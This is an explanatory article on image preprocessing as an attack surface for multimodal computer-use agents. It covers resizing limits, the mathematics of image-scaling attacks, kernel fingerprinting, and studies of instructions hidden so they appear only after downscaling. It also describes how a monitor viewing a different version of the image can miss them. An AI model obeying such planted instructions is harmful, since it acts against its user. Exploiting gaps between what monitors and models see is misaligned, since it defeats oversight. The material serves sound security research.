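# Image preprocessing as an attack surface in multimodal agents

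## How a screen image reaches the model

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software through its screen. A program takes a screenshot and sends it to a multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text. The model returns an action, such as a click at a certain point. The program performs the action, takes a new screenshot and repeats the cycle. People use such agents to fill in forms, test websites and work in applications that programs can control only through the screen.

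The image a model receives is rarely identical to the one on the display. Software captures the screen image, converts its colours, compresses it, shrinks it, sometimes crops it, and finally cuts it into small squares. This chain, from the source of the image to the model's first layer, is the preprocessing pipeline. It exists mostly to save money and time, but it also determines which pixels reach the model. An attacker who knows the steps can therefore try to prepare an image that shows one thing to a person and another to the model.

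### One turn of the agent loop

Developers call the cycle the agent loop. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the reference page for programmers building on its Claude models, explains that the model only returns requests, and an application that the developer writes and runs carries them out on the computer. OpenAI documents the same arrangement for its GPT models, and Google's *Computer use* does so for Gemini.

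Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel room. A browser first renders the booking site, turning its code into pixels. The site's owner and whoever supplied the advertisements, reviews and guest photographs decide most of what appears. The user could watch this step, but often nobody does, because the agent runs in a virtual machine whose display exists only in memory.

Next the agent software captures the display, and a capture can leave things out. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the example of dropdown menus drawn by the operating system, which a capture of the browser's own area misses. The agent then appears to fail at the task, when the actual problem is that the menu is missing from the screenshot. Other omissions are deliberate. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding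 agent, hides applications the user has not approved and keeps its own terminal window out of the screenshots.

The agent software then encodes the capture as a file. PNG keeps every pixel, while JPEG discards fine detail to reduce file size. Anthropic's *Vision* guide warns that heavy JPEG compression can make text difficult to read, and that compressing an image several times makes the damage worse.

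Next, the agent software may shrink the image before sending it, the provider's servers may shrink it on arrival, or both may. Only the provider controls the last step, which divides the image into a grid of patches, small squares that the model takes in as tokens, its basic units of input. Some pipelines first cut a large image into bigger tiles. Claude's patches measure 28 by 28 pixels and GPT-6 Astra's 32 by 32. Claude's servers also pad the right and bottom edges until both sides are multiples of 28, according to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*.

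When the model returns an action, the agent software has to find the matching point on the real screen. It multiplies the model's coordinates by a scale factor, which is the source width divided by the resized width. If the software shrank a 3840 by 2160 screen to 1280 by 720, the factor is 3, and a click that the model places at (400, 200) belongs at (1200, 600). Gemini models instead return positions on a grid from 0 to 1000 in each direction, whatever the size of the image, and Google leaves the conversion to the application. On a screen 1440 pixels wide, horizontal position 450 becomes pixel 648. On a screen 3840 pixels wide, one grid step covers almost 4 pixels.

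The user sees at most the page and the result of the click. The compressed file, the downscaled copy and the patches are not displayed anywhere unless a developer logs them.

### Size limits

Providers cap image sizes because every patch adds to the cost of a request. Anthropic's May 2026 guidance listed limits of 1,568 pixels on the long edge and 1.15 megapixels in total for the Claude 4.6 family, and 2,576 pixels and 3.75 megapixels for Claude Opus 4.7. The servers silently shrank anything larger. Anthropic said the resulting mismatch between the image the model received and the one the developer expected it to receive was the primary cause of misplaced clicks at high resolutions.

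Anthropic still has two sets of limits but now counts patches instead of megapixels. The maximum is 4,784 patches for Claude 4.7 and later models, which include Claude Fable 5.2, and 1,568 for the rest. The limits on the long edge are the same. With the current version of the computer-use tool, the servers no longer shrink an oversized screenshot but reject it with an error, so the agent's developer has to resize it first. The servers still silently shrink other oversized images by default, such as a photograph that a user uploads, though developers can switch on an error there too.

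This matters for security because the developer now picks the target size and the resampling kernel (the rule that weights source pixels to make one output pixel), and can therefore keep an exact copy of what the model received. Anthropic found that the choice of kernel made no difference to click accuracy and told developers to use whatever was convenient. That advice is sound for click accuracy, but the choice matters more to an attacker.

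End users often have no such control. Claude Code shrinks every screenshot and has no setting to change the target size. A 16-inch MacBook Pro captures at 3456 by 2234 pixels, and the model gets roughly 1372 by 887. That is about one pixel for every six on the display, although Anthropic writes on the same page that "Claude sees what you see". The reduced dimensions are the largest that fit the older budget of 1,568 patches (49 columns by 32 rows), but the newer Claude models accept three times as many.

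By contrast, for GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in OpenAI's sizing table, the servers leave an image at full size at the "original" detail setting unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels, and reject it if it needs more than 30,000 patches. A 3840 by 2160 screen needs 8,160 patches, so it is not resized. The "high" setting shrinks images to fit within 2,500 patches, and "low" shrinks them to fit within a 512-pixel square. If a developer doesn't specify a setting, GPT-5.4 uses "high", while GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra use "original". Changing only the model's name may therefore also change how an image is resized.

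For Gemini 3 and 4, Google's *Media resolution* lists a budget of 1,120 tokens per image by default and 2,240 at the highest setting, which Google recommends for computer use. The comparison below omits the Gemini models because a scale factor cannot be calculated from a token budget alone.

Anthropic's May guidance gives the example of a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3840 by 2160 screen. The sizes follow from the documented limits.

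| Pipeline | Size after resizing | Scale factor | Width of checkbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software sends 1280 by 720 | 1280 × 720 | 3.0 | 5 pixels |
| Claude 4.6 family, May 2026 limits | 1429 × 804 | 2.7 | 6 pixels |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later | 2576 × 1449 | 1.5 | 11 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, "low" | 512 × 288 | 7.5 | 2 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | about 2104 × 1183 | 1.8 | 9 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, "original" | 3840 × 2160 | 1.0 | 16 pixels |

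The scaling factor applies to both width and height, so each output pixel represents about seven source pixels at a factor of 2.7 and a little over two at 1.5. An attacker can exploit the surplus source pixels, and the higher Claude limit leaves far fewer of them.

These figures are maximums, and many agents run well below them. Anthropic advises against display resolutions above 1920 by 1080 and suggests 1024 by 768 or 1280 by 720 for general desktop work. A virtual display at either suggested size fits within every current Claude limit and needs no shrinking. The large factors arise mainly when an agent works on a person's own high-resolution screen or when someone gives it a large image file.

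### The zoom action

A screenshot loses detail when it is shrunk, so Claude's computer-use tool includes a zoom action to recover it. The model specifies a rectangle on the screen, and the agent software captures that area at full resolution, then scales it to fit within the usual screenshot size. Coordinates still refer to the full screenshot, so a click after a zoom needs no new conversion. Anthropic enables zoom by default and recommends it for file names, tab titles, status bars and other text too small to read in the screenshot.

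The nine actions listed for OpenAI's computer tool do not include zoom. For GPT-6 Astra, however, OpenAI recommends a different setup in which the model operates the interface by writing short scripts, which can both take and crop screenshots.

With zoom, a single screen can yield several images within one task, each with its own scale factor. A detail missing from the first may appear in the second. However, the agent software zooms only when the model requests it, and nothing prompts the model to do so when the shrunken screenshot shows no trace of the detail.

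### Source view, model view, monitor view

The source view is the image at its original size, as a person would see it. The model view is the image as the agent's model receives it, after the whole pipeline. The monitor view is the copy sent to a monitor, which is a classifier, a second model or a person that checks the agent's inputs or actions. This copy may have gone through a different pipeline.

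A person monitoring the agent at the display sees the source view. Anthropic and Google also offer classifiers that scan screenshots for planted instructions, and a company may add its own checker that works at yet another size. The person at the display will miss an instruction that appears only in the model view, while a full-size scanner may flag one that appears only in the source view and never reaches the agent.

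### What an attacker controls and knows

A threat model specifies what an attacker can change, what the attacker knows, and what counts as success. For agents that work from screenshots, what the attacker can change varies a great deal.

The weakest attacker controls one image on somebody else's page, such as a product photograph or a profile picture. The site may recompress that image, and the browser scales it to fit the layout, before the agent takes its screenshot. An advertiser controls a rectangle of known size but not its position or surroundings. The owner of a whole page controls the layout, the fonts and every image, and can run scripts that read the window size and adapt the page to it. None of these attackers controls the size at which the agent software sends its screenshot. An attacker whose image file a user uploads straight to the model has one advantage over the others, because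 the file skips the browser and its pixels enter the agent's pipeline exactly as the attacker arranged them.

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and the pipeline's code, and can calculate how changing each pixel would alter the output. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. The leading commercial models are black boxes, but their preprocessing pipelines are partly public. Anthropic publishes the function that computes an image's exact resized dimensions, and OpenAI publishes its patch arithmetic. Developers need both to place clicks correctly, so keeping image sizes secret is not a realistic defence.

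Two kinds of attack recur in the research. A visual prompt injection is an instruction placed in an image to make a model act against its user's wishes. It can be legible to people. OpenAI's *Computer use* lists examples such as extra instructions in a web page and interface elements that imitate messages from the user or the system, and tells developers to accept only the user's direct instructions as permission. An adversarial perturbation is a small pixel change computed to alter a model's output. It needs no words, and a person may not notice it. An injection must remain readable in the model view, but a perturbation depends on slight differences in pixel values, which compression and resizing disturb.

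An instruction planted in an image causes harm only if the model reads it and obeys it, and the resulting action is harmful. Different defences work at each point. Anthropic trains its models to resist planted instructions but warns that text on a web page or inside an image can still sometimes override the user's request. Permissions and confirmations can prevent harm even if the model obeys. Google can attach a safety decision to an action, allowing it, blocking it or requiring the user's approval. Claude can return several actions at once, so a click, some typing and a second click may complete a purchase within one turn. Anthropic therefore tells developers who ask for confirmation to do so before each action rather than after the batch.

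Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet a study's own criterion of success. If the model can read the planted text in 80 of 100 attempts, acts on it in 20 and completes the attacker's purchase in 5, the success rate is 80, 20 or 5 per cent, depending on which outcome the study counts as success.

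## Why downscaling can turn one picture into another

When agent software shrinks a 3840 by 2160 screenshot to 1280 by 720, it replaces each block of nine pixels with one. The resampling kernel determines how. Some kernels average all nine pixels, while others copy one and discard the rest. If the kernel copies, an attacker can put one picture in the copied pixels and another in the discarded ones. A person looking at the full-size image mostly notices the discarded pixels because there are more of them, but the model receives only the copied ones. Researchers call this an image-scaling attack.

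Security researchers developed the attack between 2017 and 2020, before multimodal agents existed. They worked on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "sheep" or "wolf". Classifiers of that period took small inputs of one fixed size, often 224 by 224 pixels, so almost every picture had to be resized first. Resizing a screenshot for a multimodal agent involves the same arithmetic.

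### Resizing as weighted sampling

*A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (Shocher, 2026) breaks ordinary resizing into four steps. The software projects each output pixel back to a point in the source image, gathers the source pixels around that point, uses the kernel to weight each one according to its distance, and adds up the weighted values.

*On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) lists the short formulas for the usual kernels side by side. In the table, s is the distance in source pixels between a pixel and the sampling point, along one direction.

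| Kernel | Weight at distance s |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 if s < 0.5, otherwise 0 |
| Bilinear | 1 − s if s < 1, otherwise 0 |
| Bicubic | (a + 2)s³ − (a + 3)s² + 1 if s < 1; as³ − 5as² + 8as − 4a if 1 < s < 2; otherwise 0 |
| Lanczos | sinc(s) × sinc(s/n) if s < n, otherwise 0 |
| Area | equal for every pixel in the block |

The constant a in the bicubic formula is commonly −0.5, −0.75 or −1. In the Lanczos formula, n is typically 2 or 3, and sinc(s) means sin(πs)/(πs), a wave that fades with distance. Both curves dip below zero, so some source pixels get negative weights. The software then adjusts the weights so they add up to one.

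Common libraries shrink an image in one direction and then in the other. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, write the whole operation as a product of three matrices:

D = L × S × R

S is the source image, with m rows and n columns of pixels, and D is the smaller output, with m′ rows and n′ columns. L is an m′ × m matrix that mixes the rows of the source, and R is an n × n′ matrix that mixes its columns. Both matrices depend only on the image sizes and the kernel, so an attacker who knows these knows exactly how much each source pixel will contribute to the output.

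The smallest useful case reduces an image from 4 by 4 pixels to 2 by 2. Suppose the nearest-neighbour rule copies rows 1 and 3 and columns 1 and 3. Then the rows of L are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), and R is the transpose of L. The output consists of the four pixels where the copied rows and columns cross, and the other 12 have no effect because they are multiplied by zero. If the four copied pixels are black and the other 12 are white, a person sees a white square with four black dots, but the resized image is solid black. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) introduced the attack with this case and named the 12 free pixels "camouflaging regions".

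Area averaging instead makes each output pixel the mean of a 2 by 2 block of the same square, so the rows of L become (½, ½, 0, 0) and (0, 0, ½, ½). The result is an even light grey, which is a fair summary of the source.

Averaging still leaves the attacker some freedom. Whatever the kernel, four output values cannot determine 16 source values, so many different sources share one output. *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) studied pairs of images that become identical when downscaled, and found that each pair works only for the resize operator it was built for. The choice of kernel changes how conspicuous an alteration must be to steer the output.

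### Aliasing

If a row of pixels alternates between black and white, software that keeps every second pixel produces solid black, or solid white if it starts one pixel later. Coarser stripes can also come out with the wrong spacing. If stripes repeat every 5 pixels and the software samples every 4, the output stripes repeat every 5 output pixels, which corresponds to 20 pixels of the source. Such false patterns are called aliasing.

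Under the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, samples can capture a repeating pattern only if at least two of them fall within each repetition. At a scale factor of 4, the output therefore cannot represent patterns that repeat more often than every 8 source pixels. Unless the software blurs such detail away before sampling, the detail will appear in the output as a different pattern.

Blurring an image before sampling it is called anti-aliasing, and most software does it by stretching the kernel in proportion to the scale factor. A bilinear kernel normally spans 2 source pixels along each axis, but 8 when stretched for a factor of 4. Without stretching, the kernel keeps its width while the sampling points move further apart, leaving gaps between the areas it covers. Quiring and colleagues describe the attack as "targeted aliasing", in which the attacker adds fine detail to the source, chosen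 so that its alias is the desired picture.

### How much of the source counts

For a square image, the share of source pixels that a resize uses is at most the square of the ratio of kernel width to scale factor. Quiring and colleagues derived this bound, and it explains most of the differences between kernels. The table applies the kernel formulas to a scale factor of 4, where each output pixel represents a block of 16 source pixels. It assumes a sampling point in the middle of the block for every kernel except nearest neighbour, and a = −0.5 for bicubic.

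| Kernel | Source pixels per output pixel | Share of source used | Largest weight of one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 6% | 1.00 |
| Bilinear, no anti-aliasing | 4 | 25% | 0.25 |
| Bicubic, no anti-aliasing | 16 | 100% | 0.32 |
| Area | 16 | 100% | 0.06 |
| Bilinear, anti-aliased | 64 | 100% | 0.05 |

A safe kernel has to use every pixel in the block and spread the weight among them. Bicubic resizing without anti-aliasing uses all 16, but it gives each of the middle four more weight than bilinear does, and the other 12 hardly affect the result.

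The table also shows how much the attacker must change the source image. Suppose an output pixel must become 100 levels brighter on the 0 to 255 scale. With nearest neighbour, the attacker brightens one of the 16 source pixels in the block by 100 levels, which raises the block's average by about 6. With bilinear, four pixels must rise by 100 each, which raises the average by 25. With area averaging, the attacker must change enough of the block to raise its average by the full 100.

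A larger scale factor helps the attacker except against area averaging. At a factor of 8, the average change falls to less than 2 levels for nearest neighbour and about 6 for bilinear, but remains 100 for area. If a pipeline shrinks every image to one fixed size, the attacker can raise the factor by supplying a larger file. Screens leave the attacker fewer unused pixels. Under the higher Claude limit, a 3840-pixel-wide screen is shrunk by a factor of 1.5, at which nearest neighbour uses 44 per cent of the pixels and bilinear uses all of them.

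### The attack as an optimisation problem

The attacker begins with two pictures: a source S, which people should see, and a target T, already at the smaller size, which the model should receive. The task is to find the smallest change Δ to the source that produces the target:

minimise ‖Δ‖²

such that |scale(S + Δ) − T| ≤ ε for every output pixel, and 0 ≤ S + Δ ≤ 255 for every source pixel.

The first line adds up the squared changes to all pixels, as a rough measure of what a person would notice. The tolerance ε limits how much the resized image can differ from the target. In *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019), Xiao, Chen and colleagues set it to 1 per cent of the brightness range. The final condition keeps every pixel within the values an 8-bit image can store.

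Because resizing is a matrix product, finding the attack image is a convex quadratic problem, which standard solvers handle well. The attacker can also split it into separate problems for single rows and columns. The problem doesn't involve a neural network, so the attacker needs to know the resizing kernel and the output size but nothing about the model that receives the resized image.

The limit on pixel values makes some targets harder to hide than others. Xiao and colleagues note that the worst case is a black target in a white source, because a solution may not exist, and if one does, the dark dots show up on the white background. Targets that closely resemble the source are easier. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) distinguishes global attacks, which replace the entire picture, from local attacks, which change only one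 small area. On a screenshot, a local attack could add or alter just a few words.

### Why the kernel's name is not enough

Two programs can both offer "bilinear" resizing and still use different pixels, mainly because they differ in anti-aliasing. Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three libraries and found that Pillow 6.0 widened every kernel except nearest neighbour to match the scale factor. OpenCV 4.1 and TensorFlow 1.14 kept bilinear at a width of 2 and bicubic at 4, whatever the scale factor. Area scaling was the only method whose kernel width adapted in all three libraries. Parmar and colleagues got a similar result with somewhat later versions. Pillow anti-aliased by default, but OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch's basic resizing function did not. When they shrank an image of a thin circle by a factor of 8 without anti-aliasing, the bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos results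 all resembled plain nearest neighbour.

Stretched kernels also overlap, which makes the attack harder. Xiao and colleagues list Pillow's bilinear weights for reducing four pixels to two. The weights are 3/7, 3/7, 1/7 and 0 for the first output pixel, and 0, 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7 for the second. Changing the second source pixel to adjust the first output pixel therefore also changes the second output pixel, and the attacker has to compensate by changing other source pixels.

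Resizers also differ, less obviously, in how they align sampling points with source pixels. OpenCV places the points so that, at any odd whole-number factor, each one lands exactly on a source pixel. The bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos weights are all zero at distances of 1, 2 or 3 pixels, so only that one pixel counts and the result is the same as nearest neighbour. In the old TensorFlow version, this happened at every whole-number factor. For example, shrinking a 3840-pixel-wide screenshot to 1280 with OpenCV's bilinear setting uses a factor of exactly 3, so the output keeps one pixel in nine.

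How a library rounds can matter just as much when the detail is fine enough. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) includes a synthetic 6 by 6 test image that nearest-neighbour resizing turns completely black in Pillow and completely white in OpenCV. The libraries' outputs look much the same on ordinary photographs, but an attack image is closer to the test image because its fine detail sits exactly where their results differ.

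Knowing the final image size is also not enough to predict a pipeline's output. Shocher shows that halving an image's size twice generally does not give the same result as reducing it to a quarter in one step, and that a classifier's answers changed when common libraries shrank the same pictures in several steps instead of one. If both the agent software and the provider's servers resize a screenshot, an attacker and anyone checking afterwards what the model received must both reproduce the whole sequence.

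How much the old library defaults matter today depends on which software does the resizing. *Certified Interface Aliases* audited the preprocessing of vision-language models and found pipelines that used Pillow and torchvision, PyTorch's image library, but none that used OpenCV or TensorFlow. This is reassuring for the software supplied with those models, but it doesn't extend to agent software that shrinks a screenshot before sending it, where developers choose the library themselves.

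### From a sheep to a general explanation

In the 2017 paper, Xiao and colleagues made an image of a sheep, 672 pixels wide and 224 high, that became a wolf when Caffe, a deep-learning framework, shrank it to 224 by 224. They hid one handwritten digit inside another in the same way, and found the default resizing in Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch vulnerable. They did not yet have an automatic method for making such images, and they suggested bicubic resizing as a safer choice. The sheep image was probably easier to make than it looked, because its width shrinks by a factor of exactly 3, so OpenCV's bilinear resizing, which Caffe used, would have copied single pixels.

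Two years later, Xiao and colleagues, a partly different team, supplied the optimisation method and dropped the advice about bicubic. They successfully attacked nearest neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling in all three frameworks, but had not verified attacks on area and Lanczos. They also targeted four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, which did not disclose how they resized images. This secrecy gave little protection because there were few possibilities to test. Most models of the time took square inputs between 201 and 300 pixels wide, and the team considered only two libraries with three kernels each, so 150 test images covered every combination of size, library and kernel within minutes.

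The team then hid a sheep in 935 photographs of other things. Image recognition services from Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as their most confident label for all of them. Microsoft's service tagged more than 60 per cent as sheep with a confidence above 0.9. A hidden wolf also appeared in the major web browsers when a page shrank the image, so a browser can trigger the effect before an agent takes its screenshot.

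These experiments counted the services' answers but did not test whether people would notice the hidden picture. Quiring and colleagues tested both, pairing 600 photographs with random targets at scale factors from 2 to 10. They counted an attack as successful if the five most likely categories for the resized attack image overlapped with the five for the target. The attack succeeded almost everywhere, with the one exception of Pillow's bilinear kernel, where the success rate was 87 per cent. They then asked 36 people to name what they saw in the full-size images. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, at scale factors above 5, participants saw only the source picture in most attack images. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic kernels, they always spotted the target.

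So the attacker could still produce the target despite anti-aliasing, but could no longer hide it. The same was true of area scaling, for which the team had to devise new attacks. These all produced the target but visibly ruined the source. The milder version changed the images about as much as shifting every pixel by 95 levels would. The success rate would be 100 per cent if judged only by the model's answers, but zero if concealment were also required.

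These results confirmed the team's earlier analysis, based on signal-processing theory, that the weakness comes from combining sparse sampling with a narrow kernel, not from a bug in any one library. Any resize is vulnerable if a small enough share of the source pixels carries most of the weight. This result is stronger than a list of vulnerable programs because a developer can use it to check a new kernel without running an attack.

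Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, tested how precisely the attacker must know the output size. He hid 1,000 pictures in larger ones so that they would appear when TensorFlow's default settings shrank the files to 299 pixels wide, the input size of a classifier called Inception. Inception identified the hidden picture 86.6 per cent of the time. A second classifier, VGG, received the same files at 224 pixels and never identified the hidden picture, but its accuracy on the visible one fell from 71 to 34 per cent. An attacker who guesses the size wrong can therefore still make a classifier less accurate. With anti-aliasing switched on, Inception's rate for the hidden pictures dropped to 0.3 per cent, and its accuracy on clean images fell by about 2 percentage points. Lohn did not adapt his attack to the anti-aliasing.

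*Adversarial RAW* (Li and Chen, 2022) extended the method to an earlier stage of the pipeline by altering a camera's raw sensor data so that the camera's own processing produced the attack image. When Li and Chen could not calculate how that processing would respond, they trained a neural network to imitate it.

### Why a better classifier does not help

Image-scaling attacks do not depend on a model's sensitivity to tiny changes in its input, the weakness that much research on adversarial perturbations tries to reduce. After the resize, the classifier receives an ordinary picture of a wolf, for which "wolf" is the correct label. Quiring and colleagues conclude that the attack would work even on networks fully robust to adversarial perturbations.

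Xiao and colleagues ran both the sheep image with the hidden wolf and the plain wolf picture through the same classifier. It returned "white wolf" with a score of 0.8890 for each, and its next four guesses and their printed scores also matched. In Lohn's test, Inception recognised 86.6 per cent of hidden pictures and 86.9 per cent of clean ones. A more accurate classifier would recognise more of the hidden pictures, making the attack more reliable.

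An agent that reads the hidden words is interpreting the downscaled image correctly, just as a model is when it recognises the wolf. Better image recognition cannot help, because the resize discarded the pixels that would expose the trick. Training the model to refuse planted instructions can still help.

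## Instructions that appear only after downscaling

The image-scaling attacks of 2017 to 2020 used a hidden picture to change a classifier's label. Against a multimodal model, the hidden picture can contain written instructions, which the model may follow. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, describes images that looked harmless at full size but showed text that the model took as instructions once the product had shrunk them. It reports that such images worked on six products: Gemini CLI (Google's command-line agent for programmers), Vertex AI Studio (Google's console for developers), Gemini's web interface, Gemini's API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent from another company.

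Many newer models accept images of varying size, so the fixed 224-pixel input of older classifiers has become less common. But the software around the models still shrinks large files, and that was enough for the attack to work.

Trail of Bits gives no success rates. Two later studies do, but they judged success by different criteria.

### Identifying a product's kernel

An image built for one resampling kernel generally fails on another, so Trail of Bits first had to work out how each product resized its images. Xiao and colleagues had done this by trying every likely combination. Trail of Bits instead uploaded patterns that each kernel distorts differently: checkerboards, concentric circles, horizontal and vertical bands, slanted edges, and moiré patterns, in which overlapping fine lines produce false waves.

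When downscaled by a factor of 4, a checkerboard of one-pixel squares turns an even grey under area averaging, but solid black or white under nearest neighbour. A slanted edge helps to tell the smoother kernels apart. The negative weights in bicubic and Lanczos leave a faint halo along the edge, called ringing, while bilinear only softens it.

Trail of Bits also checked how each product treated image borders and whether colours shifted. From the combined clues, it could usually identify both the kernel and the library's version of it, then pick a matching attack from those it had prepared. It did not publish which kernel each product used.

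Users normally can't see the shrunken copy, so a tester presumably has to infer these distortions from the model's description of the image. This takes only ordinary access and some test uploads. Keeping the kernel secret therefore protected these products about as little as it protected the image-recognition services of 2019.

### Letters in the dark areas

The company released its method as an open-source tool, Anamorpher, which covers nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing. For bicubic resizing, the attacker starts with an image that has large dark areas. The tool leaves the pixels that form the hidden instruction's letters unchanged and brightens the pixels around them, mainly those the kernel weights most heavily. After resizing, the area around the letters is red and the letters are still black.

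Little of the instruction shows at full size because bicubic downscaling gives a few pixels most of the weight. At a scale factor of 4 without anti-aliasing, each of the middle four pixels in a block of 16 has a weight of 0.32. Raising the red value of those four pixels by 100 levels raises the output pixel's red value by about 127, but the block's average red value by only 25. Red contributes about 30 per cent of a pixel's brightness under a common formula, so the block's average brightness rises by 7 or 8 levels on the 0 to 255 scale.

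Dark areas suit this method because a pixel value close to zero can be raised through almost the whole range. Dark pixels left unchanged also form the black letters. Anamorpher finds the changes with least-squares optimisation, which is closely related to the smallest-change calculation that Xiao and colleagues introduced.

The altered pixels are visible up close. AI Tinkerers, a network of meetings for AI developers, lists a demonstration by one of Anamorpher's authors that ends by zooming into the image to show them. Trail of Bits did not test whether people notice them at normal size. Anamorpher's technique works on only some implementations of bilinear resizing, which is consistent with Quiring and colleagues' finding that anti-aliasing makes a hidden picture hard to conceal.

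The attack also requires the image file to arrive with its pixels unchanged. In the Gemini CLI demonstration, the user uploaded the image directly, so no browser had rescaled it and no website had recompressed it. The post doesn't describe a test in which an agent screenshots a page containing the image. In that case, the browser would usually resize the image before the screenshot was downscaled. An attacker would have to predict both resizes and the image's exact position on the screen, with as little room for error as in Lohn's classifier experiment.

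### Searching by trial and error

An attacker who cannot identify the kernel might simply keep altering an image until the model responds as desired. Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, tried this on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their program adds random noise to a large picture, shrinks the result, sends it to the model with a question, and scores the response:

R = w₁s − w₂d − w₃(1 − c)

Here s is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it did not, d measures how much the image differs from the original, and c is the model's confidence in its answer. The three weights set the balance between success and concealment. The program then changes the noise and tries again, for up to 50 rounds. Zeeshan and Satti compared two ways of choosing the next change. Hill climbing keeps a change only if it improves the score, and a genetic algorithm blends pairs of altered images and adds random variation.

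The abstract reports a success rate of 84.5 per cent across varying scale factors, against 32.1 per cent for static images, which the attacker makes once and never refines. The results in the body of the paper average 89 per cent instead, with hill climbing succeeding in 87 of 100 trials and the genetic algorithm in 91 of 100. No table covers the static images or the varying scale factors. The trials used only 20 images and one model, as the paper acknowledges.

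The paper also leaves unclear what counted as a success. It says that s records whether the attack achieved "the injected prompt or adversarial goal", but not who or what decided this. A separate measure, the share of trials in which the model gave an unintended classification or response, has the same values of 87 and 91 per cent, so any unexpected answer may have counted as a success. The model's confidence fell by about 0.2 on average, which would also happen if the noise only made the image harder to recognise. The described procedure has no step that writes words into the image, and the paper shows no downscaled image in which words become legible.

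The paper lacks its most important control, which is to show the model an unaltered picture as many times as the altered one. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and each trial stopped at its first success. If every attempt had a 4 per cent chance of producing a qualifying answer regardless of the noise, 87 per cent of trials would succeed within 50 attempts. Chance alone would spread the number of rounds more widely than the paper reports, so it is probably not the whole explanation. The reported counts are also inconsistent, because hill climbing took an average of 23.4 rounds but only 12.47 calls to the model, and every round requires at least one call.

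The attack's success rate varied little between resizing kernels, from 86 to 92 per cent across nearest neighbour, bilinear and bicubic. Zeeshan and Satti take this as a sign that the attack generalises. It could equally mean that resizing had little to do with the effect, because an image that exploits one kernel's weights should work less well with another kernel. Sending the same altered images without downscaling them would have settled the question, but the paper doesn't report doing so.

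Two further claims in *Chameleon* go beyond its data. The paper calls the changes to the images imperceptible, but with hill climbing they averaged about 22 levels per colour value, which would probably show as grain in a smooth area, and nobody tested whether people could see them. The abstract reports a drop of more than 45 per cent in decision accuracy on multi-step agent tasks, but the results concern only single questions about single images. *Chameleon* describes a plausible search strategy but provides very weak evidence that the search hid an instruction in an image.

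### Letters made of texture

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, also refined their images with feedback from a model, but they checked whether the model could read the planted words. (A VLM, or vision-language model, accepts images and text.) They generated new images rather than altering the pixels of an existing photograph. They gave an image generator a description of a busy scene, such as woven cloth, a coral reef or a snowy forest from above, and a plain black-on-white picture of the words. The generator then drew a scene whose broad areas of light and dark followed the shapes of the letters.

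At full size, the leaves or threads dominate the picture. Shrinking the picture averages them away and leaves the letters. Hybrid images, optical illusions that look like one thing up close and another from a distance, work on the same principle.

Anamorpher's images work only with a resizing kernel that gives little weight to most pixels, whereas a textured scene works only with one that blends them. Anti-aliasing is the best protection against pixel-exact images, but it does not remove letters that averaging brings out. In the same study's filter tests, area averaging hardly changed the success rate. An attacker using a textured scene also does not need to know the kernel or control individual pixels.

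To improve the generator, Zhao and colleagues produced 5,000 candidate images and showed them to Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model that stood in for the targets. They kept the images whose words the model missed at 512 by 512 pixels but read at 64 by 64, trained the generator on those, and repeated the process. The share of candidates that passed rose from 30 to 65 per cent over successive pools. But a fourth round of training lowered the success rate on all four target models, from 58 to 39 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4.6, probably because the generator had adapted too closely to the images selected earlier.

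For the main test, the team combined 30 planted texts with 10 scenes and finalized the 300 images before running any target model on them. Each model received every image at 512 pixels and again at 64, with a request to describe it and report any text. Gemini 3 Pro then compared the answers with the planted text, without access to the image. An attack succeeded if the model missed the text in the large version but recovered it from the small one.

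By that criterion, the average success rate across four commercial models was 58.75 per cent. QR-Monster, an existing generator that blends patterns into natural scenes, produced images that reached 41.08 per cent without any training for this purpose. Most of the effect therefore comes from the basic technique, and the feedback loop adds to it. Models generally recovered instructions to disregard earlier context most easily, followed by direct commands. Text that imitated formatting symbols gave less stable results.

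The criterion concerns only what models reported. Zhao and colleagues do not claim that people cannot see the words, and a person who looked at a thumbnail or stepped back from the screen might well read them.

### How far the image must shrink

The team then repeated the test with the same 300 images at three larger sizes. The table shows how often each model missed the text at 512 pixels but recovered it at the smaller size.

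| Size after shrinking | Scale factor | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-Plus | Gemini-3-Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 8.0 | 60.3% | 57.7% | 62.7% | 54.3% | 58.75% |
| 128 pixels | 4.0 | 15.3% | 30.7% | 17.7% | 7.0% | 17.68% |
| 224 pixels | 2.3 | at most 10.7% | at most 10.7% | at most 10.7% | at most 10.7% | 6.85% |
| 336 pixels | 1.5 | at most 10.7% | at most 10.7% | at most 10.7% | at most 10.7% | 5.60% |

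Most of the effect is gone by 128 pixels. At 224 and 336 pixels, the texture survives the resize and still masks the letters. The low rates do not prove that models could never read the text at those sizes, because an image also counts as a failure if the model reads the words before shrinking as well as after.

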